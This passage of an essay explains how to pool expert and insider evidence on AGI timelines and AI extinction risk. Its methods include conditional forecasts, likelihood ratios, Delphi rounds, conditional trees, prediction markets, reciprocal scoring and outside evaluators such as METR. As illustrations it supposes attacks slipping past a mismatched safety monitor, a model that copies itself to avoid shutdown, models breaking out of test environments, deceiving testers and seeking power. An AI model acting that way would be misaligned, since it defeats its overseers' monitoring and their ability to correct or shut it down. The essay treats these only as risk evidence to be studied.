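The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, seven years later than the headline figure, though this treats the panel's medians as if they belonged to one person, which is only roughly right. The correction can be much larger. Someone who thinks AGI has a 10% chance of ever arriving, but would come by 2030 if it did, has a conditional median of 2030 and would look like one of the most aggressive forecasters on a list of conditional dates.

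Dates cannot be averaged when some people answer "never", because no date can stand for that answer. The adversarial collaboration asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. The midpoint of the medians is about 2247, which represents nobody's view. Probabilities that the event will happen by a given date can still be averaged, because they stay below 100% for someone who thinks it may never happen.

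The 2027 forecasts have a condition of their own: no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. The overall chance is then

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 20% = 57.5%.

Two people could agree completely about the technology and still give different overall dates because one expects governments to step in. Lifland and colleagues called for a pause in the same post as their forecast, so if the forecast persuades enough people, its condition won't be met and it can't be tested.

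Conditional forecasts can also connect timelines to risk. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament more than quadrupled their extinction estimate, from 0.38% to at least 1.5%, on the assumption that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Combined with their 13% chance of AGI by then, this implies a risk of about 0.2% if it doesn't arrive. A listener who has watched AI since 2022 and now gives AGI by 2070 a 90% chance can keep the superforecasters' views about danger and replace only their view about speed:

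0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 1.4%.

That is nearly four times their original figure but still less than half of the experts' 3%.

This kind of substitution works only if everyone interprets the condition the same way. The adversarial collaboration asked its 22 participants how their estimates of existential risk by 2100 would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten would raise their estimates, eight would lower them and four wouldn't change them, and the concerned group was split six to five. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. A panel could therefore agree about when rapid growth would come and still disagree about whether it would raise or lower the risk.

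## How could insiders' evidence be pooled instead of their conclusions?

All the pooling rules so far start from probabilities that people have already reached. A probability leaves out the facts behind it, and some facts are informative only when combined with others.

Suppose a company has a red and a blue version of a model, and a red and a blue monitoring program. Each monitor catches attacks only from the model of the same colour. Priya knows that the company is running the red model, but not which monitor it uses. Tom knows that it uses the blue monitor, but not which model it is running. All four combinations were equally likely beforehand, so Priya and Tom each estimate a 50% chance that an attack would get past the monitor.

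In fact, every attack would get past it. If Tom had seen the red monitor instead, every attack would fail, but he and Priya would still both say 50%. No formula applied to their probabilities can distinguish the two cases. Asking each of them what the other will say doesn't help either, as in Kong's example with two coin flips. But if Priya says "red" and Tom says "blue", they both know the answer.

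Real evidence is rarely this extreme, but it can work the same way, as in the earlier example of a model that can copy itself and also tries to avoid shutdown.

### Likelihood ratios for named evidence

*Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of university lecture slides, advises teams to share information rather than just conclusions. A group can do this by writing down each piece of evidence, its likelihood ratio, and who has seen it. The table shows an invented list for two insiders who both started at 10%.

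| Evidence | Who has seen it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| News that models broke out of their test environments | Both | 2 |
| Memo about a model that deceived its testers | First insider | 3 |
| Result from an unfinished training run | Second insider | 1.5 |

The first insider's estimate is 40% and the second's is 25%. Multiplying the three ratios gives 9, which raises 10% to 50%. Someone who saw only the two final probabilities might get 32% by taking the geometric mean of odds, or 67% by treating all the evidence as separate and so counting the news twice.

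Each ratio has to be right for someone who already knows the items above it. If the memo makes the training result less surprising, the ratio for that result might be only 1.2, which would lower the final probability to 44%. A listener can also apply the list to a different starting probability. Someone who started at 1% would end at about 8%.

A list also helps people find what they disagree about. Two insiders whose estimates are 40% and 5% may find that they differ only over the memo, and can then argue about how often such a memo would turn up at a safe company. Nobody has data on that, so the ratios are still judgments. The list must include reassuring evidence too, or it will mislead people as an insider who mentions only the alarming tests would. It must also state the facts themselves, because Priya's and Tom's facts each have a likelihood ratio of 1 on their own and a list of only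 ratios would miss them.

### Rounds of anonymous answers

The Delphi method is an older way for a group to exchange reasons without meeting. Bernice Brown described it in a 1968 report for RAND. Experts answer a question separately and anonymously, and a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the arguments. The experts then revise their answers, usually over several rounds, until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a senior colleague, and answering separately in the first round prevents an information cascade.

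How well the method works depends on what the coordinator circulates. Suppose three members of a panel say 10% and a fourth, who alone has read an alarming memo, says 40%. If the others see only the fourth member's estimate, they have no reason to change their own. The fourth may decide that 40% was an overreaction and move halfway to 10% in log-odds, to 21%. The panel would then agree more closely, but only because the fourth member gave the memo less weight. Priya and Tom would stop after the first round, since they already agree.

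Circulating the reasons would fix both problems, but this is harder when the reasons are secret. If only six people have read a memo, anyone who quotes it reveals that they are probably one of the six. Sharing reasons also doesn't remove differences in starting probabilities. The 2022 tournament on existential risk also had rounds and written arguments, and few participants changed their minds.

### Conditional trees

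A conditional tree links a long-run question to nearer events and shows how much each event would change the long-run estimate. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000.

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each person estimated the risk of extinction, then named reasonably likely events that would change this estimate a lot and gave the new estimate. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. They turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their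 estimate of the risk.

The researchers ranked questions by value of information, which is how much the answer should change someone's belief on average. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of a warning sign appearing at 20%. The forecaster's estimate would rise to 13% if the sign appears and fall to 3% if it doesn't, so the average change is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points. An event that would raise the estimate to 50% but has a one in 1,000 chance of happening has a lower value of information, because the average change is only about 0.09 points.

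The next table gives some of the study's highest scores, with the best question from existing forecasting platforms for comparison. A score of 100% would mean that the question's answer settles whether extinction will happen.

| Question | Share of uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or movement? | 3.55% |
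| How much revenue does deep learning bring in? | 1.68% |
| Do developers have to disable an expensive AI because it seeks power? | 1.59% |
| Does "superalignment" (making superhuman AI safe) succeed? (existing platforms) | 0.28% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two platforms. The evidence is thin because it comes from eight people, who made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. The experts were also unusually worried, with 13 of the 21 putting the chance of extinction above 10%, and the researchers had found them through their own funders and contacts. Even the top question would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

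For pooling, the attraction is that different people can supply different parts of the tree. Suppose the forecaster at 5% learns that insiders, who can see internal tests, give the warning sign a 60% chance instead of 20%. Keeping the same reactions to it gives

0.6 × 13% + 0.4 × 3% = 9%.

The forecaster has used the insiders' evidence without adopting their views on extinction. The calculation is right only if that evidence affects the probability of extinction solely through the warning sign. It also works best for events that insiders would hear about first, such as a model seeking power during testing. The superforecasters' two most informative questions were about large public harms, and access to a company's files gives little advantage in predicting how a government will respond to such harms.

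### How a market combines private evidence

In a prediction market, people can use what they know without telling anyone. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) analyses a market that opens at some probability, which traders take turns revising. A trader earns the amount by which each revision improves the forecast's score, or pays if the revision makes the score worse.

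Suppose such a market opens at 10% and uses the Brier score. An insider who has read a memo with a likelihood ratio of 3 now believes 25%. By moving the price to 25%, the insider gains about 0.25 if the event happens and loses about 0.05 if it doesn't, for an expected gain of about 0.02 given that belief. A second insider, with an independent memo that also has a likelihood ratio of 3, sees the price move, infers how strong the first insider's evidence was and moves the price to 50%, the correct probability given both memos.

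Traders might delay or bluff to profit later. Ostrovsky proved that if the contract is "separable", the price still approaches the estimate of someone who knows everything the traders know, in any equilibrium (where no trader can gain by changing strategy). A contract is not separable if, under some shared starting beliefs, every trader would expect it to be worth the same amount whatever they had seen, even though its true value may differ from that amount.

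The proof uses a hypothetical onlooker who sees only the prices and whose beliefs must eventually settle. If those beliefs settled while the price might still be wrong, separability would mean that some trader could profit by correcting it. In equilibrium, no trader passes up such a profit.

A contract on whether an attack gets past the monitor is not separable. Priya and Tom both think 50% is the right price, so neither trades. Ostrovsky uses an example with the same structure to show how markets fail. But a contract that pays in exactly one possible world is always separable. Suppose the organiser offers one that pays only if the company has the red model and the blue monitor. It opens at 25%, Priya raises it to 50%, and Tom, who can infer what she knows, raises it to 100%.

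The failure in the original market also depends on the probabilities balancing exactly. If the company used the blue monitor 60% of the time, Priya would say 60% on seeing the red model and 40% on seeing the blue one, so Tom could tell from her number which model she had seen. Ostrovsky left open whether traders who can bluff would always reach the answer in such cases.

The theorem assumes that traders share a starting probability and don't mind risk. Somebody also has to supply the money they win. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) also point out that small changes in traders' private information can destroy separability. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed, in theory and in an experiment, that prices can fail to combine information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity. The opening price then affects how much information the market combines. Hardly anyone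 has a precise belief about extinction from AI, so a market on it would probably have this problem.

### Why staff can't simply trade on what they know

At least one AI company employee has allegedly traded on confidential information. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that the engineer looked at confidential Google data, then risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. In September the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

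OpenAI has also fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets. The company has not revealed what the trades were, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Neither case is known to have involved a forecast of AI risk.

Such trades can make prices more accurate, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information for that reason. But US law restricts some of them. In February 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, warned that a trader can break the law by using confidential information in breach of a duty to an employer. The warning also covered people who can influence the event, as Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026) explains.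 The commission has since proposed rules to define the limits more clearly. Cornerstone Research's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) weighs enforcement against the information that traders bring to prices.

Since the duty is owed to the employer, a company could presumably let its staff trade in an internal market and then publish the prices. Ostrovsky lists Ford, Chevron and General Electric among the companies that have used internal markets. An AI company might still object that publishing the prices would reveal secrets. If the price of a bet on next month's benchmark score jumps from 20% to 90%, competitors learn roughly what the staff have seen.

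Long horizons discourage trading even where it is legal. At 4% interest, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth about five and a half cents today, so someone who expects a contract settling then to pay 10% more than its current market price would earn more from a savings account.

Extinction is worse, because nobody could collect on a contract that pays if humanity dies out. The price of a contract that pays a dollar if humanity survives to 2100 doesn't reveal the risk either. A buyer would compare it with a safe bond that pays a dollar on the same date, and extinction would make both worthless, so the two should cost about the same whether the buyer puts extinction at 1% or 50%. Markets are more useful for the near-term events in a conditional tree, which resolve while traders can still be paid.

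### Paying people to predict another group

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without waiting for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the other group to be accurate should do best by trying to find the right answer. Reciprocal scoring uses these predictions of other people's forecasts as the forecasts themselves, while the pivoting formulas use such predictions to correct an average.

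In the first test, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to be rewarded for accurately predicting one another's forecasts, for accurately predicting real events, or for neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third, which served as the control. In the second test, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. These estimates could not be scored against real outcomes because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy. The forecasters largely agreed, and the researchers judged that the resulting ranking of policies held up well in hindsight.

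In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose using the method for existential risk. They would also score people on how well they predict which questions and explanations others find useful. The first test shows that the incentive can make people try harder on questions with answers, but it can't show that a group's view of extinction is accurate.

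Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can also settle on an answer that took little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many will die in pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If two of them choose the same answer, the third does best to choose it too, so all three answers are stable. But if they know that at least one of them always works hard, and that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer, only 500 million is stable.

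The second assumption fails for AI risk. The sceptics and concerned participants who debated extinction for eight weeks worked hard and still disagreed widely. If people like them formed the two groups, each forecaster would mainly be guessing how many sceptics and how many concerned people were in the other group.

The method also discourages people from using private evidence. If an insider believes 25% because of a secret memo, but the other group has only public evidence and will say 10%, the insider earns the most by saying 10%. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. That works for an obscure foreign article, but no number of outsiders will find a memo on a company's private server. The organiser would have to give both groups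 access to the same confidential files.

That solves the problem of private evidence but doesn't correct errors the groups share. If both groups rely on a flawed report and say 10%, someone who notices the flaw and correctly concludes 1% earns more by repeating 10%. Paying the forecasters more would only strengthen the incentive to conform.

### Letting an outsider read the files

A company can also show its evidence to an outside evaluator who publishes a judgment. The evaluator can see facts from different departments together, which Priya and Tom needed someone to do. An evaluator with access to several companies could combine facts that their employees are not allowed to tell one another, although promising each company secrecy may limit what the evaluator can publish.

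The value of the judgment depends on whether the company can change it or can only withhold evidence. METR's assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before was published with redactions, but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. If a company could edit the conclusion too, it could make the verdict reassuring regardless of the evidence, and readers would learn almost nothing from it.

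Readers can still learn from a verdict when the evidence behind it is redacted, but they have to guess how reliable the evaluator is. Suppose an evaluator's verdict, alarming or reassuring, is correct 90% of the time. An alarming verdict has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises a reader's estimate of the risk from 10% to 50%. If the evaluator is correct only 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and the estimate should rise only to about 14%. Outside experts who could read the evidence would help narrow that range. They could also combine the evidence with facts the evaluator never saw.

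A short summary leaves out even more. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. That sentence omits METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

Evaluators can limit the damage by comparing the public and private versions of a report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. But a company can also leave evidence out without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report, found no specific redactions to comment on. Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see, and METR did not review whether leaving them out was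 appropriate.

An evaluator's approval is more informative if the evaluator sometimes withholds it. We can learn something from METR's agreement that the risk in February was very low, because METR (2026) also published its criticism of the company's argument for that conclusion.

A second evaluator adds less evidence than it seems to if both evaluators read the same files. Suppose the files point to the right answer 80% of the time, and each evaluator independently reads them correctly 90% of the time. The table shows how much alarming verdicts should raise the estimate of a listener who starts at 10%.

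| Alarming verdicts from | Combined likelihood ratio | Listener moves to |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 2.8 | 24% |
| Two evaluators with the same files | 3.8 | 30% |
| Any number of evaluators with the same files | At most 4 | At most 31% |
| Two evaluators with independent files | 8.1 | 47% |

The second evaluator can catch the first one's misreading, but neither can tell from the files alone whether they are misleading. If the company chose which documents to show, its selection could mislead both evaluators. A second evaluator is therefore most useful with access to different evidence, such as another company's records or the chance to test the unreleased models directly, which METR did not have at Anthropic.
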